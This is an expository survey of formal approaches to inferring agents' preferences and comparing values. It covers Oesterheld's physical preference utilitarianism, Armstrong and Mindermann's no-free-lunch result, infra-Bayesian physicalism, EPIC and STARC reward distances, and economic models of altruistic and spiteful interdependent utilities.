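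Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, added together. Economists usually formalise it by starting with a list of agents and a utility function for each. In *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, Oesterheld (2015) tried to start from a physical model of the world instead, without being given the agents or their utility functions.

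The world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells, each in one of a few states, with a fixed rule that computes the next state of the whole set from the present one. A structure is any finite set of cells together with their states. Bo at a given time step would be one structure, and his left shoe would be another. A history h is the full sequence of states from the first step onwards, and a utility function u assigns a number to each history.

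To find out what a structure wants, Oesterheld considers how someone might study a very odd organism. She could put it in different surroundings and see what it brings about. If some quantity rises wherever the organism goes, perhaps it wants that quantity to rise. But entropy rises almost everywhere, with or without the organism, so a rise in entropy is poor evidence of a preference for entropy. Very complicated or specific goals also seem less likely from the start. Bayes' theorem combines these considerations:

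$$P(u\mid str@i)=\frac{P(str@i\mid u)\,P(u)}{P(str@i)}.$$

Here str@i is the event that the structure exists at time step i. Oesterheld interprets P(str@i | u) as the probability that an approximately rational designer who wanted to maximise u would have chosen this structure for that time step. The term needs an interpretation because a purely physical world contains no further fact about what the structure "really" intends. He suggests using Solomonoff's prior for P(u), which favours utility functions with short descriptions, much as AIXI favours simple environments.

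Suppose Bo could have only three goals. With some invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Possible goal | Prior | Probability that a designer with this goal chooses Bo's structure | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| That people tell the truth | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.91 |
| That entropy increases | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 |
| That exactly this structure exists | 1 in a billion | 1 | 0.0001 |

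Entropy starts with the higher prior but loses to truth-telling, because a designer who wanted entropy could have chosen almost anything.

Bo's welfare in a history is then the average of all the utility functions he might have, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

$$U_{str@i}=\sum_u P(u\mid str@i)\,u(h).$$

This has the form of an expected utility, which would normally estimate some actual utility. Oesterheld denies that there is an actual utility to estimate. Only the structure exists, so there is no further fact about Bo's welfare beyond the average.

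The last step adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step:

$$\sum_i\sum_{str@i}\sum_u P(u\mid str@i)\,u(h).$$

Nobody has to decide which structures are agents, because for a non-agent such as a stone, nearly all the probability should go to constant utility functions, which rank all histories equally and so don't affect any choice. The sum may be infinite or depend on the order of addition, but two histories can often still be compared by adding up the differences between them.

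Oesterheld lists several limits. No computer can carry out the calculation, and the likelihood requires an account of rational choice, which decision theorists still dispute. The standard theory's problem of choosing a scale for each utility function also remains. Finally, trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, because even a patch of 100 cells contains 2^100 sets of cells. The sum counts Bo once as himself and again for every version of him that lacks a cell or includes a piece of his chair. Ann could skip the sum, since she only wants Bo's welfare function, but then she has to decide which cells are Bo.

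The prior also gives less protection against made-to-measure goals than the table suggests. A designer who wanted exactly this structure would be almost certain to choose it, so only the prior can keep that goal's posterior low. But a program can specify the structure by describing the goal of truth-telling and then picking out Bo from the structures that suit it. With the numbers above, this takes about 10 bits for the goal and 7 for the choice, plus a fixed overhead for combining them. So if a program can compute the likelihoods, the made-to-measure goal's posterior is lower than truth-telling's only by a factor that depends on the overhead, however complicated Bo is. (The prior of one in a billion amounts to an overhead of 13 bits.) If Bo wanted only to be exactly as he is, he would almost always have what he wants, and Ann would learn nothing from consulting his preferences.

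### Behaviour and simplicity are not enough

Oesterheld's designer is approximately rational, but people often aren't, and many of their mistakes are systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer about someone's values without knowing how rational that person is.

A person can be modeled as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and confusion. An observer who sees the policy π has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π.

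Suppose Bo answers all Ann's letters. At least four pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Sensible: mostly gets what it aims for | Bo wants to stay in touch with Ann |
| Perverse: does what a sensible planner would do for the opposite reward | Bo wants to be rid of Ann |
| Indifferent: answers letters whatever the reward function | Zero everywhere, so Bo wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Bo in fact does, 0 for anything else |

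Observing Bo further can't show which of the four pairs is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows Bo's whole policy, including what Bo would do in situations that never arise, and all four pairs predict that policy perfectly. Any reward function will fit if it is paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces Bo's policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't identify what Bo wants by choosing the simplest pair that fits his behaviour, the way scientists usually choose the simplest theory that fits their data. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In any pair that fits Bo's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function gives his policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent and greedy pairs can be built from the policy with a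 few extra lines of code, so they are almost as simple as any fitting pair can be. Turning the sensible pair into the perverse one takes only two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish what Bo wants from its exact opposite.

They also argue, without a proof, that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complicated than the indifferent and greedy ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of these people would have to specify how much of each price came from bias and how much from liking chocolate. The policy doesn't contain this information, and different judges would supply different answers. For example, when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's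 puzzle, the respondents disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The errors could be serious. If an agent has no idea which reward function is right, then for any policy it follows, there is some reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

One objection to the result is that simplicity depends on the programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the reasonable pair is the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and claim their result only for languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. One suggestion is to count running time as well as length. This would penalize the greedy planner, which has to run the whole policy again for each action it considers, but a small change to the code removes that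 delay, and the indifferent planner runs the policy only once anyway. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which rules out the indifferent and greedy pairs but not a mixture that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

A more serious objection is that people infer one another's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Oesterheld's assumption that the designer is approximately rational is also normative. It rules out the perverse Bo, but under it, Bo's mistakes also tend to count as preferences. If he regularly misses the last post, the formula gives some weight to the hypothesis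 that he likes missing it.

Whether Bo shares Ann's values depends partly on which of his actions she regards as mistakes. If he values generosity but is often stingy, she can treat the stinginess as a lapse or as what he really wants, and his conduct is the same either way.

Examining how an agent makes its decisions might reveal its values better than watching its behaviour alone. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, and she decides to call. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident play that he has the tens. In this hand, the two motives give exactly opposite rewards for calling, but they correspond to different programs. The first computes her chance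 of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The second computes it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who could read the program would know Alice's motive, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really stood for that. This is harder to establish for a human brain, whose variables have no labels.

### Values defined on computations

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021), an agent's values concern which computations the world runs. Physical details matter only through the computations they carry out. If Ann cares about Bo, she cares whether the computation that is Bo takes place and what happens in it. Her values are defined on the same domain whatever physics she comes to believe, so the theory avoids ontological crises.

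The theory needs to define what it means for the world to run a computation. Let Γ be a set of "computational universes", each of which assigns an output to every program under consideration. Most of these universes assign the wrong output to some programs. A physical history is consistent with some subset α of Γ. If every universe in α assigns a program the same output, the history depends on that output, and the world has run the program. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If a history is consistent with both 16 and 42 as answers, then nobody in it has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

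A function called the bridge transform takes an agent's joint beliefs about computations and physics, and returns beliefs about which computations are running. Suppose a program that might be part of Bo outputs yes or no, and Ann has no idea which. She believes that a letter will arrive with probability 0.9 if the output is yes and 0.3 if it is no. The difference, 0.6, measures how much the letter depends on the output. The bridge transform therefore assigns a probability of at most 0.4 to the program not running. It sets no upper limit on the probability that the program is running, because details Ann hasn't examined might also depend on the output.

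Ordinary probabilities don't work here because they make nearly every program count as running. If Ann is certain that 2 + 2 is 4, every history she considers is consistent with only that answer, whether or not anything in it computes the sum. She has to be uncertain about the output without assigning it a probability. Infra-Bayesian theory represents this uncertainty as a set of distributions. The agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

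To recognise an agent, Kosoy and Appel compare a program G with chance. Let G\* be the policy that G carries out, and L(π) the expected loss from a policy π, where lower is better. If the comparison policies come from a distribution ξ, the program's intelligence relative to that loss function is

$$g=-\log \Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[L(\pi)\le L(G^*)\big].$$

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as G, then g is 10 bits. A program with a high g for some loss function is unusually good at keeping that loss low, which is a reason to treat the loss function as its goal. Kosoy later used this idea in PreDCA, a proposal for an AI that would find its user among the programs already running when it was switched on and then act on the user's utility function. PreDCA favours utility functions that are simple and on which few random policies would do as well as the user's own. Oesterheld's formula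 also favours simplicity and unusual success, and both methods assume that an agent is good at achieving its goal. Kosoy hopes to prove that the goals of a sufficiently intelligent program are nearly unambiguous.

This approach appeals to Ann because it takes into account more than Bo's behaviour. A Bo who shares her values and one who only acts as though he does could write the same letters, but they probably run different computations to produce them, as the two Alices do. An Ann who uses this approach can care about that difference, unlike an AIXI agent.

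### The monotonicity condition

The drawback of Kosoy and Appel's theory is that it restricts what an agent can care about. The bridge transform never rules out that a computation is running, so it can't support a preference that a computation not run. Roughly, the more computations the world runs, the better the agent must consider it. Kosoy illustrates this with a selfish agent whose only possible experiences are being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent must consider having neither experience the worst case and having both the best. It can prefer red to green, but it can't prefer having neither experience to being in the green room.

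Monotonicity implies that death is always the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and that an extra copy of itself never makes things worse. It also implies that, for an unselfish agent, nothing is worse than the destruction of everything it cares about. Ann might well prefer no Bo to a Bo who is in constant pain, or to one who has come to hate everything she stands for, but monotonicity rules out both preferences.

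Kosoy and Appel find this odd and suggest several responses. People may not be perfect physicalists, because they evolved without any need to be. An agent may never be certain that death is the end, so an apparent preference for death may be a belief about an afterlife. The formalism may be wrong, or perhaps we should accept its consequences. The afterlife explanation seems a strained way to explain why someone would want another person's suffering to stop.

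Ogren removes the restriction by changing the bridge transform. The new version starts from the possibilities in which no more computations run than the beliefs require, and discards those included only because any computation might be running. Ann can then count a computation as bad. Kosoy and Appel had considered and rejected a simple repair along these lines. They wanted a more detailed physical theory to always sharpen an agent's beliefs about which computations are running, and they expected the agent to have trouble learning without this property.

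### Goals as predictions

All the methods so far identify Bo's values from outside his own view of the world. A 2026 proposal instead identifies them from what he expects. An embedded agent's world model includes a model of the agent itself, and some events in it are likely only because the agent will act to bring them about. The proposal treats those events as the agent's goals. Bo expects the sun to rise tomorrow and his letter to reach Ann on Friday, but only the letter's arrival counts as a goal, because it depends on his going to the post office.

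This definition would let Ann find Bo's goals without deciding how rational he is, if she could read his world model. But Bo expects to leave footprints in the snow on his way to the post office, and they too will be there only if he goes, so the definition would wrongly count them as a goal. It would also leave out a peace treaty that he may long for but doesn't expect to see. Finally, it requires Bo to assign probabilities to his own acts, which Spohn and Levi say he can't do while deliberating.

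Ngo's *On Goal-Models* makes the related suggestion that intelligent agents have goal-models instead of utility functions. A goal-model is the same kind of thing as a world model, but it represents how the agent wants the world to be, which can include the peace treaty. Ngo calls the idea inchoate because he doesn't know exactly what a world model is.

### One cake, three meanings of sharing

Even if Ann knows exactly what Bo values, she still has to decide what counts as sharing her values. There are at least three candidates. Ann and Bo might rank possible worlds in the same way, with utility functions that differ at most in their zero point and unit. They might have the same self-centred preference, one that refers to its holder, such as "that I be fed". Or they might simply behave alike.

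The three differ when there is only one cake. Ann wants to have it and reaches for it. The table compares her with three versions of Bo.

| Bo | Same ranking of worlds? | Same self-centred preference? | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to have the cake himself | No, the opposite | Yes | Yes, he reaches for it |
| Wants Ann to have the cake | Yes | No | No, he passes it to her |
| Doesn't care about cake but copies whatever Ann does | No | No | Yes, he reaches for it |

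The first Bo and Ann have the same preference in the sense that both would describe it as "that I have it". But the world Ann likes best is the one he likes least. The second Bo agrees with Ann about which world is better, so he acts differently.

In Kosoy and Appel's notation, one preference can lead to two rankings. Their loss function can take the agent's own program as an input, which is how they distinguish "maximizing my own happiness" from "maximizing Alice's happiness". Ann and the first Bo have the same function until each puts in their own program, and then the functions rank the worlds in opposite orders. Oesterheld's utility functions have no input for the agent's program. They are defined on complete histories, so Bo's wish becomes a wish about the structure at a certain place and time. Oesterheld includes the time step in the evidence because two identical structures at different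 times would otherwise get the same utility function, and neither could care about its own happiness without caring equally about the other's.

If Ann cares about people who share her values, the first Bo counts as one of them under the second and third meanings, so she would care about him because he wants to take her cake.

### The distance between two reward functions

People rarely agree or disagree completely, so Ann may want to know how close Bo's values are to hers. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, a measure of how close two reward functions are. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number to each move from state s to state s′ by action a.

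EPIC starts by removing differences that can't affect which policy is best. Ann's reward function might give her a point for entering the kitchen and take it back when she leaves. Adding or removing rewards of this kind, which engineers call potential shaping, changes her running score but not her best plan. EPIC replaces R with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

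where γ is the factor by which each step's reward is discounted relative to the one before, and S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Two reward functions that differ only by potential shaping come out the same. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions, over some chosen distribution of moves, and turns it into a distance between 0 and 1:

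$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

If the rewards in the cake example depend only on where the cake ends up, the adjustment just subtracts each person's average reward. When either Ann or the first Bo must get the cake, with equal probability, their rewards have a correlation of −1 and the distance is 1, the largest possible. The distance between Ann's reward and that of the Bo who wants her to have the cake is 0.

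Suppose the cake might also go in the bin, which is worth 0 to both. If the three outcomes are equally likely, the correlation between Ann and the first Bo is −0.5 and the distance is 0.87. If the cake goes in the bin 98 times in 100, the distance falls to 0.71, about the same as for two people with unrelated preferences, even though neither has changed their mind about the cake. The distance depends on how much weight the comparison gives to the outcomes where they conflict, and whoever makes the comparison has to choose that weight.

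EPIC also ignores scale. Bo is at distance 0 from Ann whether he mildly prefers that she have the cake or would die for her to have it, so she can't use the measure to decide what regard weight to give him. Nor does EPIC account for which moves are possible or how likely an action is to succeed. STARC, a later family of distances from Joar Skalse and colleagues, takes account of the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. Its distances give upper and lower bounds on how badly someone could do by one reward function while pursuing the other.

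Both measures assume that the two reward functions are defined on the same states and actions, so Ann and Bo need a common world model before anyone can compare their values. If her model contains people and letters and his contains only quantum fields, nobody can calculate a correlation until one model is translated into the other. Ogren makes a similar point about Cartesian agents. Their rewards are defined in terms of their own actions and observations, so even two agents in the same room have rewards on different domains. Physicalist agents' rewards all have the same domain, and Ogren concludes that defining when two such agents have the same reward function is trivial. It is less trivial when the function has a blank for the agent's own program, because two functions may match before the blank is filled in but differ afterward.

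Translating between two people's models requires the same choice. Ann and the first Bo are at distance 1 if the translation pairs states by where the cake is, but at distance 0 if it pairs the state in which Ann sees cake on her own plate with the one in which Bo sees cake on his. De Blanc's procedure, which looks for states that produce the same observations, would favour the second pairing and so assign identical values to two people fighting over a cake.

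## Utilities that depend on other agents' utilities

Knowing what Bo values doesn't tell Ann how much he should count with her. Suppose each has settled on a regard weight for the other, a for Ann and b for Bo. The earlier example, in which both weights were a half, then becomes a general pair of equations, where the payoffs $x_A$ and $x_B$ are what an outcome is worth to each before counting the other:

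$$U_A=x_A+a\,U_B,\qquad U_B=x_B+b\,U_A.$$

The part of Ann's utility that comes from Ann herself has to be her payoff, not her utility. Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, considers the case where her utility is an average of itself and Bo's. It would then equal Bo's, and nothing that happened to Ann would matter to her.

Putting the second equation into the first gives $U_A=x_A+a\,x_B+ab\,U_A$, and so

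$$U_A=\frac{x_A+a\,x_B}{1-ab},\qquad U_B=\frac{x_B+b\,x_A}{1-ab}.$$

Let Ann's payoff be 3 and Bo's 6. The table compares three pairs of equal weights. Its last column shows the results of recalculating both utilities three times, starting from the payoffs alone.

| a and b | Solution for Ann and Bo | Recalculating from 3 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 and 10 | 6 and 7.5, then 6.75 and 9, then 7.5 and 9.375 |
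| 1 | None | 9 and 9, then 12 and 15, then 18 and 18 |
| 2 | −5 and −4 | 15 and 12, then 27 and 36, then 75 and 60 |

With weights of 1, Ann's utility has to be 3 more than Bo's and Bo's has to be 6 more than Ann's, which is impossible. With weights of 2, the equations have a solution, but it makes no sense, because two people who are doing well and love each other get negative utilities. If Ann's payoff rises from 3 to 4, her utility falls from −5 to about −5.3, and Bo's falls too. As Ray and Vohra (2020) recall in *Games of Love and Hate*, the economist David Pearce objected in 1983 that no plausible adjustment process could lead to such a result. If Ann's payoff drops, she should feel worse, which should make Bo feel worse, and so on without end.

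Each time Ann's happiness passes to Bo and back, it returns multiplied by ab, so her total is $x_A+a\,x_B$ times the geometric series $1+ab+(ab)^2+\cdots$. This series sums to 1/(1 − ab) only if ab lies between −1 and 1. If both weights are 2, ab is 4 and the sum is infinite, but the formula gives −1/3. Jamison therefore defines utilities as the limit of repeated recalculation, under which this pair has no utilities.

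The weights a and b each depend on the choice of scales, but their product ab doesn't, because doubling all of Bo's numbers halves a and doubles b. So whether the two weights are jointly too large is a fact about Ann and Bo, not the scales used.

When ab is below 1, the denominator is positive and the same for every outcome, so Ann ranks outcomes by $x_A+a\,x_B$. Bo's regard for her makes her happier but doesn't affect what she chooses.

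### The condition for many agents

When two people each add 0.5 times the other's utility to their own payoff, the equations for their utilities have a solution. If a third person, Cy, joins and each person adds half of each of the other two's utilities, the sum of the three utilities must equal itself plus the sum of the three payoffs. The equations then have no solution unless the payoffs add up to zero.

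For any number of people, the equations are

$$U_i=x_i+\sum_{j\ne i}a_{ij}\,U_j,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the weight person i gives to person j. Moving all the utilities to the left gives a matrix with 1 in every diagonal place and $-a_{ij}$ elsewhere. This matrix has a dominant diagonal if there are positive numbers $h_i$ such that, for every i,

$$h_i>\sum_{j\ne i}h_j\,|a_{ij}|.$$

The numbers $h_i$ are a choice of units. The condition requires that, in some set of units, the absolute values of the weights each person gives to everybody else add up to less than 1. Three friends who each give the other two a weight of 0.4 meet the condition, since 0.8 is less than 1. Two people meet it whenever ab is between −1 and 1, so Ann can give Bo a weight of 3 if he gives her one of 0.25. If her payoff is 3 and his is 6, her utility is 84 and his is 27.

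The condition works because each recalculation of the utilities shrinks the largest error. If we guess the utilities of the three friends with weights of 0.4 and the worst guess is out by 10, one recalculation brings every error down to 8 or less, the next to 6.4 or less, and so on towards zero. Every starting guess therefore leads to the same solution, which must be the only one. A rise in somebody's payoff always raises her own utility, and if all the weights are positive it never lowers anyone else's. Each person therefore has a single ranking of allocations (who gets what), even though the equations are written in terms of utilities.

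A set of mutually dependent utilities is a coherent system if every outcome has exactly one solution and repeated recalculation doesn't send the utilities to infinity. Pearce gave sufficient conditions in 1983, as did Hori and Kanaya in 1989. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) based the subject on dominant diagonals and extended it to infinitely many people, such as an endless line of generations. With infinitely many people, the solution must also be bounded. For example, if each generation adds half of the next one's utility to its own payoff, then adding 1 to the first generation's utility, 2 to the second's, 4 to the third's and so on turns any solution into another. If the payoffs are bounded, only one solution is bounded.

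If utilities depend on each other nonlinearly, the equations can have several solutions or none. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, both can be 0 or both can be 1. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives an example with no solution. In it, a small gain for one person always adds less than the same amount to the other's utility, but the fraction approaches 1 as they get happier. When both take the action that is best for themselves, the equations require each to be slightly happier than the other, which is impossible. To guarantee exactly one solution, the fraction has to stay below 1 by some fixed margin.

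### Romeo, Juliet and spaghetti

*Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (Bergstrom, 1989) presents one version of the problem as a puzzle. Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other. They have hedonimeters on their abdomens and wear flimsy clothing, so presumably each can read how happy the other is.

Suppose Romeo and Juliet have one bowl of spaghetti to divide, and each one's payoff is the logarithm of his or her share, so that extra spaghetti matters less the more one has. If they give each other weights of 0.5, each would like two thirds of the bowl. Although they love each other, they both want a larger share whenever Romeo's share is between a third and two thirds.

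A coherent couple, however devoted, never has the opposite quarrel, in which each pushes the bowl towards the other. Romeo wants to give up a forkful only if a times its value to Juliet exceeds its value to him. Juliet wants to give it back only if b times its value to Romeo exceeds its value to her. Both conditions can hold only if ab is greater than 1, which coherence rules out.

If we use the formula anyway with weights of 2, it divides by −3, so both lovers get happier as either of them gets less spaghetti.

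### Equilibria among people who love or hate one another

So far the payoffs have been given, but Ray and Vohra let people choose them. Each person's utility can depend in any way on her own action and on other people's utilities, so she may love others, hate them, or feel a mixture of the two. Other people's actions affect her only by making those people better or worse off. Ray and Vohra study Nash equilibria, where nobody can gain by changing only her own action.

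Ray and Vohra prove that every such equilibrium is Pareto optimal here, meaning that no other combination of actions would make someone better off and nobody worse off. By contrast, game theorists usually expect such equilibria to be wasteful when people affect one another. Ray and Vohra assume that each utility varies continuously with the others, that the system is coherent, and that every smaller group is also coherent when everyone else's utility stays fixed.

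The proof for two people starts from the fact that Ann gains by changing her action exactly when she would gain with Bo's utility held fixed. In the linear case, this holds because an action that adds 1 to her payoff adds 1/(1 − ab) to her utility, which is positive. Suppose that Ann and Bo are in equilibrium but that a different pair of actions would make both of them better off. Under the new actions, each person's utility can be drawn as a curve that depends on the other's utility, and the two curves meet at the better pair of utilities. But neither person gains by switching alone, so when the other's utility is at its equilibrium level, each person's curve is no higher than their own equilibrium utility. Ray and Vohra show that the curves must then cross a second time, which would give the new actions two solutions, and a coherent system allows only one.

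Their counterexample for incoherent systems, which Bergstrom constructed, involves Hatfield and McCoy. Each enjoys whiskey, can drink up to one unit of it, and gives the other's utility a weight of −2. The solution of their equations is

$$U_H=-\tfrac13x_H+\tfrac23x_M,$$

and the same with the names exchanged. Each does better by drinking less, so in equilibrium neither drinks and both have a utility of 0. If both drank their fill, both would have 1/3.

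The prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a wasteful equilibrium, doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem doesn't apply to it. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does, and that if only one cooperates, she gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2. Ray and Vohra show that we can write this as a game of hatred. If a cooperator's utility is 9 minus twice the other's, and a non-cooperator's is 6 minus twice the other's, we get the correct payoffs for all four outcomes. But the weights are again −2, so the system isn't coherent. It can be made coherent only by letting the utilities jump at certain points, which breaks the continuity assumption. The dilemma can't be treated as a game of hatred under the theorem because each prisoner is harmed by what the other does, regardless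 of how the other feels about it.

Jamison points out that regard can still help in a real prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, Ann cooperates if her weight for Bo is above 0.5, whatever he does and however selfish he is. If both weights are 0.4, neither cooperates, even though their utilities form a coherent system and both would be happier if they both cooperated. Coherence makes equilibria efficient only when people affect each other solely through their utilities.

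### Weaker assumptions

Heifetz and colleagues use a different equilibrium, called an affective equilibrium, in which each person takes the others' utility levels as given and chooses her best action, and the others' actual utilities match those levels. Ann doesn't need to trace how her happiness affects Bo, then Cy, then herself again. The utilities need to be consistent only at the equilibrium, so other combinations of actions may have no solution.

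Heifetz and colleagues replace Ray and Vohra's bound with the requirement that mutual affection not reinforce itself. Whenever everybody's beliefs about everybody's utility shift away from a consistent set, at least one person's actual utility, recalculated from the new beliefs, must move less than its believed value did, or in the opposite direction. In matrix terms, the matrix of weights described above must have a positive determinant, and so must every smaller matrix left after deleting some people's rows and columns. For two people, this means that ab is less than 1. If utilities also vary smoothly with actions and with one another, every affective equilibrium is Pareto optimal.

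Heifetz and colleagues point out that in the linear case Ray and Vohra's bound requires both a and b to be between −1 and 1. Part of the difference between this bound and the new condition is only a matter of units, because an Ann with a weight of 3 and a Bo with one of 0.25 satisfy the bound once her utility is rescaled. The substantive difference is that the new condition also allows strong feelings in opposite directions. If Ann gives Bo a weight of 2 while he resents her and gives her −1, payoffs of 3 and 6 result in utilities of 5 and 1, and a higher payoff for Ann raises her utility, as it should. But if each person's utility is repeatedly recalculated from the other's previous one, starting from 3 and 6, the utilities go to 15 and 3, then 9 and −9, then −15 and −3, and the swings keep growing. Heifetz and colleagues accept that such a solution would not survive slight misperceptions.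 Whether it describes how two people would feel depends on whether they arrive at their feelings by adjusting to each other, as Jamison assumes.

Neither theorem covers the bowl of spaghetti, because Juliet can't eat what Romeo has eaten. Suppose they have equal plates and can't pass food to each other. If he puts a weight of 3 on her utility and she puts 0.25 on his, both would be happier if she had some of his spaghetti. Letting people give doesn't always solve this. Kenneth Arrow found that voluntary gifts among more than two people generally lead to inefficient results, even when everyone is benevolent. Heifetz and colleagues trace such failures to a hidden dependence on other people's actions, through the rules for giving or the limited supply.

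### Caring about utility and caring about consumption

Economists call Ann's concern for Bo non-paternalistic if she cares how well he does by his own standards, and paternalistic if she cares about what he has and does. For example, her concern is paternalistic if she wants him sober whether or not he likes it.

*Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) divides non-paternalistic altruism into two kinds. Ann can care about the value Bo gets from his own outcome, or about his whole utility, which includes whatever he gets from caring about others. Bell and Keeney (2009) argued for using only the former, to avoid double counting and circularity. Simon and colleagues prefer whole utility because they consider it a truer account of what Bo wants, and they think people may find it easier to judge a friend's overall well-being than one component of it.

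For two people in the linear model, the choice makes no difference to behaviour, because Ann ranks outcomes by $x_A+a\,x_B$ either way. It matters when Bo cares about Cy. If Ann gives Bo's whole utility a weight of 0.5 and Bo gives Cy 0.5, then Ann gives Cy's payoff a weight of 0.25, even if she has never heard of him. If Bo hates Cy and gives him −0.5, Ann's weight for Cy is −0.25, so she prefers Cy to do worse, other things equal.

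Paternalistic concern creates a different problem. Suppose Bo drinks and Ann smokes. Each gets 1 from their own habit but loses 2 if the other indulges, because they disapprove of the other's habit. Left alone, both indulge and end up at −1, while both would be at 0 if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Amartya Sen used conflicts of this kind in 1970 to show that respecting people's private choices can leave everyone worse off. Ray and Vohra's theorem implies that the conflict disappears when people care only about one another's utilities and the system is coherent. In that case, they say, a libertarian must also favour Pareto optimal outcomes.

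In *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Mori (2026) asks what a society should do when people care about one another's outcomes. Mori defines individual sovereignty as the condition that if two lotteries differ only in what may happen to one person, society must rank them as that person does. Requiring a passenger to wear a seat belt can violate this condition because, although society and the passenger both want to avoid injury, society may impose more caution than the passenger would choose.

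Sovereignty covers only choices where one person's outcome is at stake, but it also constrains how society ranks all other choices. Mori assumes that Bo doesn't care how his own outcomes are correlated with other people's. Sovereignty then makes society indifferent to such correlations too, and since society also maximises expected utility, its utility must be a sum with one term for each person. Each term must rank that person's outcomes as that person does. So society adds up people's self-regarding utilities, the value they get from their own outcomes, with some positive weights. People's feelings about others can affect only the weights.

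In the case of the drinker and the smoker, this society prefers that both indulge, although each would prefer that neither did. Mori accepts this and gives up the principle that society should follow unanimous preferences. Eden and Piacquadio, also writing in 2026, keep that principle and get nearly the opposite result, a society whose choices depend almost entirely on what people want for one another.

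One argument for Mori's side is that adding up whole utilities favors people whom others care about. If Ann gives Bo a weight of 0.5 and he gives her none, their utilities total $x_A+1.5\,x_B$, so his payoff counts for more because she cares about him. But Mori's own way of choosing the weights has a similar effect. It assumes that everyone ranks outcomes by a positive weighted sum of people's self-regarding utilities, as a coherent pair with positive weights does, and that society takes the geometric mean of the ratios people use. If Ann gives Bo weight $a$ and he gives her weight $b$, she counts his payoff $a$ times as much as hers and he counts it $1/b$ times as much, so society counts it $\sqrt{a/b}$ times as much. When both weights are 0.25, the two payoffs count equally. If Ann's weight on Bo then rises to 1, society counts his payoff twice as much as hers, so caring more about him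 reduces her influence.

Sovereignty also constrains less when few choices affect only one person. It does not restrict how to divide the bowl of spaghetti, because any change to Romeo's share changes Juliet's.

### What a fixed weight leaves out

Suppose Ann gives Bo's utility a weight of 0.5 and he gives hers none. Payoffs of 3 for Ann and 6 for Bo then leave both with a utility of 6. If Bo comes to give Ann's utility a weight of 0.5 as well, their utilities rise to 8 and 10. Ann gains only because Bo is happier, and an extra helping of spaghetti could have pleased her as much. Her weight for him, a, stays at 0.5 because it was chosen before the calculation began, so it can't depend on whether he cares about her. Jamison deliberately left out most reciprocity of this kind to see how much a simpler model could explain.

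Ray and Vohra's version is more flexible, since Ann can love Bo when he is miserable and hate him when he is doing well. In one of Heifetz and colleagues' examples, a person's own action determines whether she is sympathetic or spiteful. But in all these models, Ann's utility depends on Bo only through the number $U_B$. The same level of happiness counts equally for her whether Bo is happy because people tell the truth or because they believe his lies.

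## Caring about others according to their values

Suppose Ann values truthfulness and learns that Bo is happy because the people around him tell the truth. She now wants to help him more. One possible reason is that people who value truthfulness tend to promote it, so Bo may be useful to her. Another is that she cares about his values in themselves, so his happiness would matter more to her even if he could never affect anyone's honesty again.

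### Allies and like-minded people

An ordinary utility function can handle the first reason. Suppose Ann wants the village to build a library, which would have a utility of 10 for her, and there is a 20 percent chance that it will. She has £100 to give away. Bo also wants the library, and if he gets the money, his campaign will raise the chance to 50 percent. Cy would rather have a car park, and giving him the money leaves the chance at 20 percent. Giving the money to Bo therefore has an expected utility for Ann that is 3 higher than giving it to Cy (0.3 × 10). Her utility function depends only on whether the library is built, and Bo's values affect only the probabilities.

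Even an AIXI agent could have this instrumental preference. It gives Ann no reason to favour Bo over an impostor who campaigns just as hard, and it ends once the village has built the library. It also leads her to favour people with influence over people without any. It doesn't lead her to favour everyone who shares her values in some sense. The version of Bo who wants the cake for himself has the same self-centred preference as Ann, which makes him her rival.

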